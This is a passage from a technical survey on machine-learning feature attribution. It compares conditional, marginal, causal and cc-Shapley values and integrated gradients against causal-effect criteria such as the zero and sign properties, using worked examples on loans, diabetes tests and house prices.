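Accumulated local effects avoid most of these rows by changing a feature only slightly, and only in rows where its value is already close to the one in question. The method then adds up the resulting changes in output. In the spline example, it gives B a slope of 1 below zero and 2 above, which is correct for the formula and both trees. It cannot help with A, because A never changes while B stays the same, so no data from this population could show what A does on its own.

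Rozenfeld avoids the impossible inputs by dividing the cases into groups in which every combination of values can occur. In this example, the groups are cases with positive B and cases with negative B. He calculates Shapley values within each group, using the group's own average as the baseline. The two baselines differ, and he uses causal knowledge to assign the difference. If B determines A, he assigns the difference to B, and A receives zero. If A determines the sign of B, he assigns it to A. This method therefore requires causal knowledge, which changing one column did not.

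He tried the approach on about 680,000 French motor insurance policies. The new attributions differed considerably from the standard ones for bonus-malus, which depends strongly on the driver's age. For features other than bonus-malus and age, the two methods nearly agreed. The true effects are unknown, so the experiment cannot show which attributions are better, but it suggests that the choice of method matters mainly for features that depend strongly on each other.

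### Effects on the real outcome

Running a model cannot by itself reveal what would happen in the world. The most reliable method is to assign the values of A at random and compare average outcomes. Raskutti and colleagues list three conditions under which the observed distribution P(Y|A=a) equals P(Y|do(A=a)):

- Exchangeability: the value a case receives is unrelated to how it would respond to any value. Randomisation ensures this.
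- Consistency: a case that receives the value a has the outcome it would have under do(A=a).
- Positivity: every value in the comparison has a chance of occurring.

Without randomisation, one can sometimes correct for the factors that influence both A and the outcome. Suppose a bank phones some borrowers to remind them of a payment, and mostly picks those who have missed payments before. These are invented results for 1,000 borrowers:

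| Paid on time | Called | Not called |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments before | 240 of 400 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| No missed payments | 95 of 100 (95%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| All borrowers | 335 of 500 (67%) | 410 of 500 (82%) |

The bottom row suggests that calls lower the rate of payment by 15 points. In each group, however, borrowers who got a call paid more often. Back-door adjustment averages the rates of the groups according to their size in the whole population:

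E[Y|do(A=a)] = Σ over b of E[Y|A=a, B=b] · P(B=b)

Each group makes up half of the borrowers. If the bank called everyone, 77.5% would pay on time (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 95%). If it called nobody, 70% would pay on time (0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90%). The ACE of a call is the difference, +7.5 percentage points.

A model that has learned the four rates in the table gives the same answer. With "called" in every row its average prediction is 77.5%, and with "not called" it is 70%. Zhao and Hastie observe that this holds in general, because partial dependence and back-door adjustment have the same formula. The curve then shows an effect on the real outcome as well as on the model's output, provided that the model predicts the average outcome accurately and the other features meet Pearl's back-door criterion. The criterion has two parts:

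1. None of the other features is a consequence of A.
2. Together they block every back-door path, meaning every path between A and Y that starts with an arrow into A. Roughly speaking, each such path represents a common cause.

The first part would fail if calls led borrowers to set up automatic payments and the model used automatic payment as an input. Holding that input fixed would remove part of the benefit of calling. Zhao and Hastie found a similar problem in data on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. Prices rise with distance from the centres of employment, but the curves fall when the other features are held fixed, at least close to the city. They suggest that distance raises prices indirectly, for instance through lower crime, while buyers comparing otherwise equal areas pay more to live near the centre.

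If the second part fails, the estimate is confounded. Had the bank not recorded missed payments, the estimate would be −15 points, and no one could detect the mistake from the remaining data. Adding more features doesn't always help, because holding fixed a common effect of two variables creates an association between them, which can open a new path between A and Y.

Zhao and Hastie's analysis of air pollution shows how much judgement this involves. In three different models, house prices hardly change with the concentration of nitrogen oxides until it reaches about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, and then they drop. Interpreting the drop causally requires assuming that pollution influences none of the other features and that those features block all back-door paths. Zhao and Hastie think the first assumption is quite reasonable but call this their own subjective judgement, and they leave open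 whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding. They recommend using such plots to suggest hypotheses that a randomised experiment or a carefully designed study can then test.

Positivity matters here too. If the bank had called every borrower with missed payments, there would be no uncalled borrowers in that group from whom to estimate the payment rate the formula needs. A trained model would still produce a number, but only by extrapolating. Zhao notes that positivity is closely related to the problem of impossible inputs. Using such inputs is defensible when measuring an effect on the software's output, because the program does return those values, but not when measuring an effect on the real outcome, because nobody has observed what happens in those cases.

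### When the graph is wrong

Adjustment and total effects both rely on a causal graph, and the graph may contain errors. *Causal Integrated Gradients* includes a test of how much such errors matter for attributions that use a graph to credit indirect effects. The researchers removed true arrows, reversed them or added false ones. One of their datasets simulates a network of genes, some of which drive the development of a cell. The score measures how well the attributions pick out the genes responsible, and with the correct graph it was 97.8. The table gives the scores after errors in the part of the graph that contains the driving genes:

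| Error | 25% of arrows | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| True arrows removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| True arrows reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

Reversing a quarter of the arrows in the graph did more damage than removing half of them. Errors among background genes that play no part in the development hardly mattered, with every score above 96. A second simulation, which compared the attributions with known causal effects, showed the same pattern. When a related test left one of a feature's two causes out of the graph, the typical error in the indirect effects was 74–79%, compared with about 29% in a similar test with the full graph.

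The explanation given for why the false arrows did no harm is that the method estimates each arrow's strength from data and finds almost none for a false one. This is plausible for the test, because the true causes stayed in the graph and accounted for the feature's variation. But estimating strength from data would not protect against a hidden common cause. In the two-feature example where an unrecorded C causes both A and B, someone who wrongly drew an arrow from A to B would find a strong relation in the data and report a total effect of 0.8 instead of 0. People usually draw a false arrow because the two features are correlated, so the test probably understates the danger.

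Loftus and colleagues suggest calculating the effect under every plausible graph and showing the range. In the two-feature example, the range would run from 0 to 0.8, so nobody could say whether a non-zero attribution for A violates the zero property.

### When an estimate counts as zero

Even with the right graph, an estimated effect is rarely exactly zero. The exception is a feature that the model's formula ignores, whose direct effect on the output is zero in any dataset. But many models give even a useless feature a small weight because they fit some of the noise in their training data. Estimates of effects on the real outcome also vary with the sample.

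In the bank example, the estimate of 7.5 points has a standard error of about 3.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 13.5. With 100 borrowers in the same proportions, the estimate would still be 7.5 points, but the interval would run from about −12 to 27. The effect would be statistically significant in the larger sample but not in the smaller one.

A test of this kind is therefore a poor way to decide which features should receive zero. Raskutti and colleagues describe the problem in genetics, where some researchers exclude genes whose response to an intervention falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on the test's statistical power and shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. With more data, fewer features would count as having no effect, even though the effects had not changed, and an attribution method could start to violate the zero property just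 because the sample was larger.

It seems better to choose the smallest effect that would matter before looking at the data. If the bank doesn't care about differences below 2 points, it can treat the effect as zero when the whole confidence interval lies between −2 and 2, and as real when the whole interval lies outside that range. The interval from 1.5 to 13.5 meets neither condition, so the sample of 1,000 is too small to decide between the two. Showing that calls have no effect that matters would take roughly 9,000 borrowers, even if the estimate were exactly zero.

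For a feature with many values, the comparison has to cover all pairs of values. When a model has many features, some will appear to have effects by chance. If 100 features have no effect, testing each at the 5% level flags about five on average, unless the analyst corrects for the number of tests. The attributions also need a tolerance around zero, because software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature orders and background cases, and the estimate of a true zero can be slightly positive or negative.

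## Zero attribution for features without an effect

The zero property requires a zero attribution for A in every case if E[Y|do(A=a)] is the same for every value a. Several older axioms sound almost identical but define "no effect" differently, and papers use the same name for different axioms.

### Four meanings of "no effect"

In game theory, a player A is null if adding A to a coalition never changes its value, so that v(S ∪ {A}) = v(S) for every coalition S without A. Under the null-player axiom, or dummy axiom, such a player receives zero. Shapley values satisfy this axiom for any value function v because each is an average of the differences v(S ∪ {A}) − v(S).

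Under the corresponding axiom for models, a feature gets zero attribution if the function f does not depend on it. Janzing and colleagues list this as "sensitivity" among the properties of integrated gradients. Raskutti and colleagues use the original name, Sensitivity(b), which distinguishes it from Sensitivity(a). Sensitivity(a) requires a non-zero attribution for a feature if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the two predictions differ. Many people also call Sensitivity(b) the dummy axiom, although a feature can be a dummy for f without being one for v.

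*On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) proposes an axiom of causal irrelevance. It requires that a feature A get zero attribution if setting A to its value in the given case leaves the whole distribution of Y unchanged, whether or not any of the other features are also set to their values.

| Axiom | A must get zero if |
|---|---|
| Null player | A adds nothing to the value v of any coalition |
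| Sensitivity | f has the same output for every value of A, whatever the other inputs are |
| Causal irrelevance | setting A does not change the distribution of Y, whichever other features one also sets |
| Zero property | the expected Y under do(A=a) is the same for every a |

Jung and colleagues combine causal irrelevance with three other axioms. The attributions must add up to the effect of setting all features, features with equal effects must get equal attributions, and the attributions of any group of features must approximate the effect of setting that group. They prove that only causal Shapley values satisfy all four axioms. Although they stress that the axioms do not fix the value function in advance, the approximation axiom requires the best fit to E[Y|do(X_S = x_S)], which is the causal value function. Anyone who prefers another value function therefore has a reason to reject that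 axiom. *CAGE* (Breuer, Sauter and colleagues, 2024) applies the same axioms to global attributions, which divide a model's overall accuracy among its features.

The zero property in the table is the most demanding of the four, because its condition is the easiest to meet. Let A and B be independent fair coins, and let the model output 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Whatever value either coin has, the output is 1 half the time, so the ACEs of A and B are both zero. When A=1 and B=0, the prediction is 1, which is 0.5 above the average. A complete attribution must divide this 0.5 between A and B, so it cannot satisfy the zero property, which requires both attributions to be zero.

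So no complete attribution can satisfy the zero property for every model if "no effect" means only an ACE of zero. Shapley values give each coin 0.25 here, which seems reasonable because each coin does affect the output once the other has landed. A fairer version of the zero property would require a zero for A only if setting A changes nothing, no matter which other features one also sets.

### Three value functions and an irrelevant feature

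The model that outputs B and ignores A shows how the value functions differ. In a case with A=1 and B=1, all three value functions agree that v(∅) = 0.5, v({B}) = 1 and v({A, B}) = 1, so the attributions depend only on v({A}):

φ_A = ½ [v({A}) − 0.5] + ½ [1 − 1]

φ_B = ½ [1 − 0.5] + ½ [1 − v({A})]

The marginal value function does not change B's distribution, so v({A}) = 0.5. The conditional one is computed from the cases with A=1, 90% of which have B=1, so v({A}) = 0.9. The causal one gives 0.9 if A causes B and 0.5 otherwise.

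| Attributions of A and B | A causes B | B causes A | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.3 |
| Marginal | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Causal | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |

If B causes A, or if the two have a common cause, A has no effect on the output in any context. Conditional values give it 0.2, so they violate even the weaker version of the zero property. Marginal and causal values give it zero. If A causes B and A stands for the real property, the zero property allows the conditional, marginal and causal values. If A stands for the input field, it has no effect in any of the three graphs, and only the marginal values are right in all three.

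Janzing and colleagues make their case against conditional values with a more extreme example, in which the two features always agree. The ignored feature then gets 0.25 when both are 1. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, derives a formula for linear models with two features. If both have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is ρ, and the model is β₁X₁ + β₂X₂, then the conditional value of X₁ is

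φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If the model ignores X₁, β₁ is zero and the attribution to X₁ is ½ρβ₂x₁. An ignored feature therefore gets credit in proportion to its correlation with a feature the model uses. Rescaled to these units, the example in the table has ρ = 0.8, β₂ = 0.5 and x₁ = 1, which gives 0.2 again.

Conditional Shapley values can give A a nonzero attribution without violating the null-player axiom, even though the model f ignores A. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom applies to the value function v, not to f. When A joins the empty coalition, the conditional value rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so A is not a null player in that game. The axiom therefore doesn't guarantee zero attribution for features that f ignores, which is the guarantee someone studying f needs.

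Rozenfeld also tries to show where the unwarranted credit comes from. He supposes that causes must join a coalition before their effects. If A causes B, A joins first and gets 0.4, which leaves 0.1 for B. If B causes A, B joins first and gets the entire 0.5. The averages are 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, which are the conditional values. He concludes that conditional values mix two opposite assumptions about which feature causes the other.

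The arithmetic alone does not prove this, since with two features any Shapley value is the average over the two orders. The more convincing argument is that the conditional calculation changes B as if A caused it when only A is known, and changes A as if B caused it when only B is known. A causal graph without cycles cannot contain both an arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to A.

The dispute has practical consequences because of SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues note that its inventors, Lundberg and Lee, justified it with conditional values but computed marginal ones as an approximation, assuming that the features were independent. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues think this made the results worse, because the marginal values were already the right quantity.

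### Information instead of influence

Defenders of conditional values can accept all of this and reply that the values describe information. Someone who learns only that A=1 should raise the expected prediction from 0.5 to 0.9. Someone who already knows B learns nothing more about the prediction from A. The attribution of 0.2 is the average of these two gains, 0.4 and 0, and it correctly describes what A reveals about the prediction.

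Such information can matter, for example when A is gender and B is a feature that closely tracks it. Raskutti and colleagues describe demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, as the requirement that predictions be statistically independent of the protected attribute. The model doesn't use A, but it violates demographic parity because it predicts 1 for 90% of one gender and 10% of the other. An auditor could notice the problem from A's conditional value of 0.2, but not from its marginal value of 0.

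Conditional values also don't depend on how a model uses redundant inputs. If A and B always agree, a model that outputs B and a model that outputs ½A + ½B make the same predictions on all real cases. Raskutti and colleagues use a pair of this kind to show that dependence on a feature can be a property of the formula that no data reveal. When both features are 1, conditional values give A 0.25 under either formula, while marginal values give it 0 if the model outputs B and 0.25 if it outputs ½A + ½B.

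The reply gives conditional values a clear meaning, but one that can't be judged by the average causal effect. In two of the three graphs, changing A because of its attribution of 0.2 won't change the outcome. If attributions are supposed to describe information, one would at least expect a zero for any feature that is statistically unrelated to the outcome, but conditional values don't guarantee that either.

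### Suppressor variables

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a blood test for diabetes. Some patients have eaten breakfast although their doctor told them not to. The glucose reading G depends on the carbohydrates C in the breakfast and on the disease Y, which 15% of patients have:

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

C has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The appendix labels 25 and 10 as variances, but its calculation uses 10 as a standard deviation. A model predicts the disease from G and C as accurately as possible. C and Y are independent because what a patient ate that morning is unrelated to whether they have diabetes.

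Suppose a patient has G=140 and C=100. Given the reading of 140 alone, the risk of diabetes is 61%. Given both values, it is 2%, because the large breakfast accounts for 40 of the 140. Learning C before G leaves the estimated risk unchanged, while learning it after G lowers the estimate by 59 percentage points. The conditional Shapley value of C is the average of these two changes, about −30 percentage points. Plotted for many patients, these values make a large breakfast appear to protect against diabetes.

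This happens because glucose is a collider in the graph, a variable where two arrows on a path meet, here one from breakfast and one from diabetes. Among patients with a high reading, a large breakfast can explain the reading without diabetes, so breakfast and diabetes are negatively related in that group, which epidemiologists call collider bias.

Carbohydrate intake is also a suppressor variable. It improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature, even though by itself it contains no information about the outcome. Researchers have discussed such variables since the 1940s, and Martin and Haufe remark that the definitions partly contradict one another. They define a suppressor as a feature that is connected to the outcome in the graph by a path with a collider.

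Martin and Haufe judge attributions by the statistical association property, a criterion from earlier work by Wilming, Haufe, Clark and their colleagues. It requires an attribution of zero for every feature that is statistically independent of the outcome. According to Martin and Haufe, Wilming and colleagues showed that suppressors cause many popular attribution methods to violate this criterion. Haufe and colleagues had observed in 2014 that even the weights of a linear model violate it. In the diabetes example, the best model uses G − 0.4·C, so C has a negative weight.

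One simple solution is to measure how much each feature changes the expected outcome when nothing else is known. This always satisfies the association property, but it misses features that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe try to show this with the product of two fair coins that take the values 0 and 1. Their example is incorrect as printed, because learning that one coin is 1 raises the expected product from 0.25 to 0.5. A model that outputs 1 if the two coins differ is a valid example, because neither coin alone gives any information about the output.

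Their remedy, causal context Shapley values or cc-Shapley, treats the feature under examination differently from the rest. One observes the value of A but sets the other features S by intervention:

φ_A = weighted sum over S of {E[Y | A=a, do(X_S = x_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]}

The weights are the usual Shapley weights. If someone sets the glucose level from outside, it no longer depends on breakfast or disease. Glucose is then no longer a collider, so carbohydrates remain uninformative and C gets zero attribution. If C is the context, no correction is needed, and glucose gets credit for what it reveals about the disease given the breakfast.

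Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets a cc-Shapley value of zero if every path between it and the outcome is blocked, because setting other features cannot open a blocked path. If the data are faithful to the graph, this covers every feature that is independent of the outcome. Faithfulness fails in the example with two coins, where each coin causes the output but is independent of it, and cc-Shapley gives each coin 0.25. The method therefore detects combinations only where it violates the association property as literally stated.

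### Which zero is right?

For the patient with G=140 and C=100, the prediction is 13 percentage points below the average. The attributions, in percentage points, are:

| Method | Glucose | Carbohydrates | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | +17 | −30 | −13 |
| Marginal | +26 | −39 | −13 |
| Causal, for the model's output | +23 | −35 | −13 |
| cc-Shapley | +17 | 0 | +17 |

Whether zero is the right attribution for carbohydrates depends on whether the outcome is the model's prediction or the disease. Entering a larger value for C lowers the predicted risk, so an engineer should see a negative attribution. Breakfast has no effect on the disease itself in this example, so the zero from cc-Shapley is correct for that outcome. But the glucose reading has no effect on the disease either, and cc-Shapley gives it 17 points.

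Martin and Haufe deliberately accept nonzero attributions for features without an effect. They think that also setting the examined feature by intervention would delete too much association. It would remove every attribution in their example, since both features are either consequences of the disease or unrelated to it. Their values are therefore causal only in how they treat the context. In the two-feature example, if Y is the model's output, cc-Shapley gives A 0.2 in all three causal graphs, because A is always associated with the output. It satisfies the association property in this example but violates the zero property in two of the graphs.

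The last column of the table shows another drawback. The patient's predicted risk is far below average, yet the only non-zero cc-Shapley value is positive. An explanation consisting of these two numbers omits the reason for the low prediction, which is that breakfast accounts for the high reading. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their values generally don't add up to the prediction, and they consider it essential to treat the features unequally in order to remove collider bias.

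The method worked as intended in simulations. In 3,000 random linear causal models, observing a second feature usually changed the first feature's coefficient strongly where the second feature acted mainly as a collider. Setting the second feature by intervention left the coefficient unchanged in those cases. In another simulation, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values made it look protective because blood sugar is a consequence of both body mass index and diabetes. The cc-Shapley values had the right sign.

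A test on real protein measurements is harder to interpret because nobody knows the correct attributions. The new values resembled each protein's association with the target more closely than ordinary Shapley values did. The method needs the causal graph, assumes no hidden common causes, and requires two fitted models for every feature and every context. It explains the best possible prediction of Y, so it is not designed to find faults in a particular trained model.

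### What the guarantees cover

Raskutti and colleagues prove two guarantees that a feature without an effect gets zero attribution. The one-step proof for integrated gradients is that if f does not change with a feature anywhere along the path from the baseline to the input, the slope for that feature is zero along the whole path, so its attribution is zero.

For causal Shapley values, the lemma as displayed derives a zero attribution from the condition that E[f(X)|do(A=a)] is the same for every a, which means an ACE of zero. But its proof uses the stronger condition that A has no effect in any context, so that v(S ∪ {A}) = v(S) for every coalition S. The sentence introducing the formula does state this stronger condition. Jung and colleagues, and Breuer and colleagues following them, include it in the axiom itself.

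In the diabetes model, the ACE of carbohydrate intake differs from its causal Shapley value. Eating more raises the glucose reading, and the model subtracts exactly the amount that the meal added. The distribution of predictions stays the same whatever people eat, so the ACE of the real carbohydrate intake on the model's output is zero at every value. But if an intervention also sets glucose to 140, the model still subtracts for the meal, even though the meal no longer affects the reading. The average prediction is 73% with glucose set to 140, and 2% with carbohydrates set to 100 as well. The causal Shapley value of carbohydrates is half of that drop, or −35 points.

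A feature can therefore have a non-zero causal Shapley value even when its ACE is zero. A non-zero value means that the feature affects the output in some context, possibly one that arises only when someone manipulates other features too.

### What a zero attribution proves

The guarantees also hold in one direction only. A zero attribution does not show that a feature has no effect, because contributions of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose A and B are independent fair coins and the model has these outputs:

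| | B=0 | B=1 |
|---|---|---|
| A=0 | 0 | 1 |
| A=1 | 3 | 0 |

The average output is 1. In a case with A=1 and B=1, A raises the expected output from 1 to 1.5 when added first, and lowers it from 0.5 to 0 when added after B. Its Shapley value is ½ × 0.5 − ½ × 0.5 = 0. This holds for the marginal, conditional and causal versions, because the features are independent and neither causes the other. Yet setting A to 1 instead of 0 raises the average output by 1, and changing A in this case would change the output from 0 to 1.

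Integrated gradients can fail in the same way. Suppose the model's output is a·(20 − a), where a is a dose in milligrams, and the baseline is no dose. The output rises to 100 at 10 mg and returns to 0 at 20 mg. For a patient on 20 mg, the positive slopes on the first half of the path cancel the negative slopes on the second half, so the attribution is zero. A feature also gets zero whenever its value equals the baseline, however strongly the model responds to it, because the formula multiplies the average slope by the distance from the baseline.

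Raskutti and colleagues present cancellation as a limit on what one may infer, but do not claim that it is common. They know of no general condition that rules it out for causal Shapley values, and no study that establishes how often it occurs. An exact zero from cancellation should be rare because it requires a numerical coincidence. Attributions close to zero are a greater concern because users often ignore the lowest-ranked features.

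The separate contributions v(S ∪ {A}) − v(S) are better evidence for a claim that feature A has no effect than their average is. In the example they are +0.5 and −0.5, which shows that the feature has an effect. Raskutti and colleagues describe a recent method, MinShap, that replaces the average with the smallest contribution. The method assumes that a feature that adds nothing to one coalition adds nothing to any larger one. Under this assumption, a value of zero means that the feature contributes nothing once all the others are known.

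A feature can correctly receive zero attribution for prediction and still have a causal effect. If A affects the outcome only through B, then A adds no predictive information once B is known, but changing A would still change the outcome. A researcher looking for points of intervention could therefore discard the most useful one because its attribution is zero.

### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

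When A causes B and the model f outputs B, sensitivity requires A's attribution to be zero, because A does not appear in f. The four axioms of Jung and colleagues require it to be 0.2, which is A's causal Shapley value, because only causal Shapley values satisfy those axioms. No attribution can therefore satisfy both sensitivity and the four axioms, but the zero property allows either value.

Sensitivity is the better axiom for debugging. An engineer who sees an attribution of 0.2 for A may search the program for a use of A that does not exist. Crediting A also lowers B's attribution from 0.5 to 0.3, although B is the only feature the model uses.

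In a fairness audit, sensitivity can hide a protected attribute's indirect influence on predictions. A lender could delete gender from the inputs, keep a feature that gender influences, and be guaranteed a zero attribution for gender. Counterfactual fairness, as Raskutti and colleagues describe it, requires the distribution of predictions to be the same whatever value an intervention gives the protected attribute. With gender as A and the retained feature as B, the lender's model violates this requirement because A affects the output through B. A causal Shapley value of 0.2 for A at least shows that A has an effect.

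Jung and colleagues offer a compromise for users who want indirect causes to get zero attribution. The user chooses which features should receive credit, such as the direct causes of the outcome, and reduces the causal graph to those features. The causal Shapley values of the smaller graph then divide the total among them. For the model that outputs B, B is the only direct cause, so it gets the whole 0.5, as sensitivity requires.

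The compromise works less well if the model uses A just a little. Suppose it outputs B + 0.01·A. A is then a direct cause and stays in the graph, so it gets credit for its effect through B as well as for its small direct effect. Its attribution jumps from 0 to 0.205, although no prediction has changed by more than 0.01. Its marginal Shapley value would rise only from 0 to 0.005.

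## Agreement in sign between attribution and effect

A non-zero attribution implies that a feature has an effect and whether that effect is positive or negative. A method can be right that the feature has an effect but wrong about its sign. *AttributionLab* (2023) found this for DeepSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, and *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) likewise concludes that a method can be accurate about one without being accurate about the other.

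To state the sign property exactly, let a be the value of A in the case at hand and let a′ range over the baseline values of A. The effect to compare with the attribution is

D(a) = E[Y|do(A=a)] − average over a′ of E[Y|do(A=a′)]

The attribution must have the same sign as D(a), unless D(a) is zero. If the baseline is a single value a′, D(a) is ACE(a, a′). If the features are independent and the baseline is their usual distribution, the average on the right is the average output.

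### A contrast with the baseline is not a slope

Suppose a model outputs f = 2A + B, where A is independent of B and has a mean of 3. In a case where A = 1, setting A to 1 makes the expected output 4 lower than its average, so D(1) = 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. The Shapley value of A is also −4. Yet raising A by one unit raises the output by 2.

The attribution of −4 and the effect of +2 are both correct. The attribution compares A=1 with a typical value of A, while the effect is the change in output per unit increase in A. A user who lowers A because its attribution is negative would push the output further down. Dividing the attribution by the distance from the baseline recovers the slope, −4 / (1 − 3) = +2. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls this quotient the per-unit attribution. For integrated gradients, it is the average slope along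 the path from the baseline to the input.

Slopes don't explain how far a prediction is from its baseline. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, consider a firm whose spending abroad is the product of the amount it buys, the price and the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5, although spending rose by only 86.

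The sign also depends on which baseline counts as normal. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature, and compare its predictions for two 13-degree days, one in autumn and one in winter. Marginal Shapley values explain both predictions in the same way. Suppose the average temperature is 10 degrees over the year, 15 in autumn and 4 in winter. Compared with the yearly average, 13 degrees is warm and raises the prediction on both days. Compared with the seasonal averages, it is warm for winter but cold for autumn, so temperature should get a negative attribution on the autumn day. Heskes and colleagues think the seasonal comparison is closer to how people explain things, because people contrast what happened with what would have been normal in the circumstances.

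The sign of an attribution can also depend on the scale of the output. Suppose a feature alone determines a credit score, which is 0, 2 or 10 with equal probability, and the bank approves every score above 1. For an applicant with a score of 2, the attribution is −2 if Y is the score, because the average score is 4. If Y is approval, coded as 1 or 0, the attribution is +1/3, because the bank approves two thirds of applicants. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) reports such reversals between different outputs of the same model and finds them counterintuitive, since a higher score never makes approval less likely. But D(a) changes sign in the same way, so neither attribution violates the sign property. Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies report the choices their attributions depend on. For signs, the baseline and the output scale are essential to report.

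### How correlation can reverse a sign

In the two-feature example, A and B agree with probability 0.9. Suppose the model now outputs f = B − 0.2A, so A slightly lowers the output. When A=1 and B=1, the output is 0.8, compared with an average of 0.4.

| | A causes B | B causes A | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of changing A from 0 to 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total effect of changing A from 0 to 1 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
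| Conditional Shapley value of A | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Marginal Shapley value of A | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Causal Shapley value of A | +0.1 | −0.06 | −0.1 |

The conditional value is positive because cases with A=1 usually have B=1 as well. Learning that A=1 raises the expected output from 0.4 to 0.7. If B is already known, learning A lowers the expected output from 0.82 to 0.8. The average of these two changes, +0.3 and −0.02, is +0.14. If the correlation were so weak that the features agreed less than two thirds of the time, A's own effect would outweigh it and the conditional value would be negative.

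If A causes B, the marginal value has the sign of the direct effect, while the conditional and causal values have the sign of the total effect. Which sign is correct therefore depends on which effect the attribution should follow. In the other two graphs, both effects are negative, so the conditional value has the wrong sign for either effect.

Causal Shapley values can also have the wrong sign, even when the causal graph is correct. Let A cause B and let the output be f = B − 0.6A. Changing A from 0 to 1 then has a total effect of +0.2, but when A=1 and B=1, the causal Shapley value of A is −0.1. A method proposed by Heskes and colleagues splits this value into a direct part of −0.3 and an indirect part of +0.2. The value includes all of the direct effect but only half of the indirect one, because in half of the orders B is already fixed when A joins the coalition, so A can no longer influence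 the output through B. If A always joined first, the indirect part would be +0.4.

Asymmetric Shapley values avoid this by allowing only orders in which causes join before their effects. A then gets +0.1, which has the same sign as the total effect. This is the better choice here if the total effect is what matters and only one number can be reported. Reporting the two parts separately seems better still, because it shows that A has effects in both directions.

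*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a simpler reason conditional values can also go wrong. When features are continuous, often no two cases in a dataset share a value. Knowing any one feature then identifies the case, so whichever feature joins first gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average. Averaging over all orders gives every feature the same attribution, and therefore the same sign. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features had identical conditional values. Averaging over similar cases reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on how similar the cases have to be.

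### When one case differs from the average

An attribution and the average causal effect (ACE) can have opposite signs even if the features are independent. Let A be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let B be 1 with probability 0.9 and −4 otherwise, and let the model output A·B. The average of B is 0.5, so changing A from −1 to +1 raises the expected output from −0.5 to +0.5, which gives an ACE of +1. D(1) is +0.5.

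In a case with A=1 and B=−4, the output is −4. When A joins first, it raises the expected output from 0 to 0.5. When it joins after B, it lowers the expected output from 0 to −4. The marginal Shapley value is the average of these changes:

φ_A = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × (−4) = −1.75

A's negative attribution violates the sign property, but it would be odd to call it a mistake, because switching A to −1 in this case would raise the output from −4 to +4. The positive ACE comes from the other 90% of cases and doesn't describe A's effect in this one.

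The Shapley value doesn't reliably match the sign of the effect in an individual case either. If B's rare value were −0.4 instead of −4, A's attribution in the rare case would be +0.23, even though changing A from −1 to +1 would lower the output there by 0.8. The Shapley value mixes the average effect with the effect in the individual case, and it takes the sign of whichever is larger in magnitude.

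In *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020) define the COUNTER score, which isolates the individual case. It is the actual output minus the expected output when A takes a random value and all other features keep theirs, which in the example is −4 − 0 = −4. They show that with n features, the Shapley value is 1/n of this score plus terms for smaller coalitions. In the example, the COUNTER term is −2, and the average effect contributes the remaining +0.25.

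Bertossi and colleagues computed COUNTER scores and Shapley values for loan decisions coded as 1 for rejection and 0 for acceptance. A feature's COUNTER score can't be negative for a rejected applicant, because changing the feature can't raise the decision above 1. Shapley values can be negative, and some of theirs were. A negative Shapley value may mean that a feature usually helps applicants, even though changing it alone wouldn't affect this applicant's decision.

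The right number depends on the decision. Someone who must choose one value of A for everybody needs the ACE. Someone who can change A in a single case needs the effect in that case, which for a model's output takes two runs of the model. Effects for groups of similar cases fall between these two. The Shapley value is a way to divide the difference between this prediction and the average one, and it doesn't determine what to do about A.

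With independent features, the sign property holds on average. For each coalition, the average contribution of A across all cases with A=a is D(a), so the average marginal Shapley value in those cases is also D(a). In the example, among cases with A=1, A gets +0.75 in the nine out of ten where B=1 and −1.75 in the rest, for an average of +0.5. A method can therefore be correct on average for the population while many of its individual attributions have the opposite sign.

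### The impossibility theorems

Many users want to know what would happen if a feature changed a little from its present value, rather than its average effect or the contrast with a baseline. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a large class of attributions can't be used to answer this question. Their theorems apply to every method that is complete, in the sense used so far, and linear. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

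Marginal Shapley values have both properties, and so do integrated gradients under mild smoothness conditions. A method with both properties cannot reliably show how the model behaves near the case being explained.

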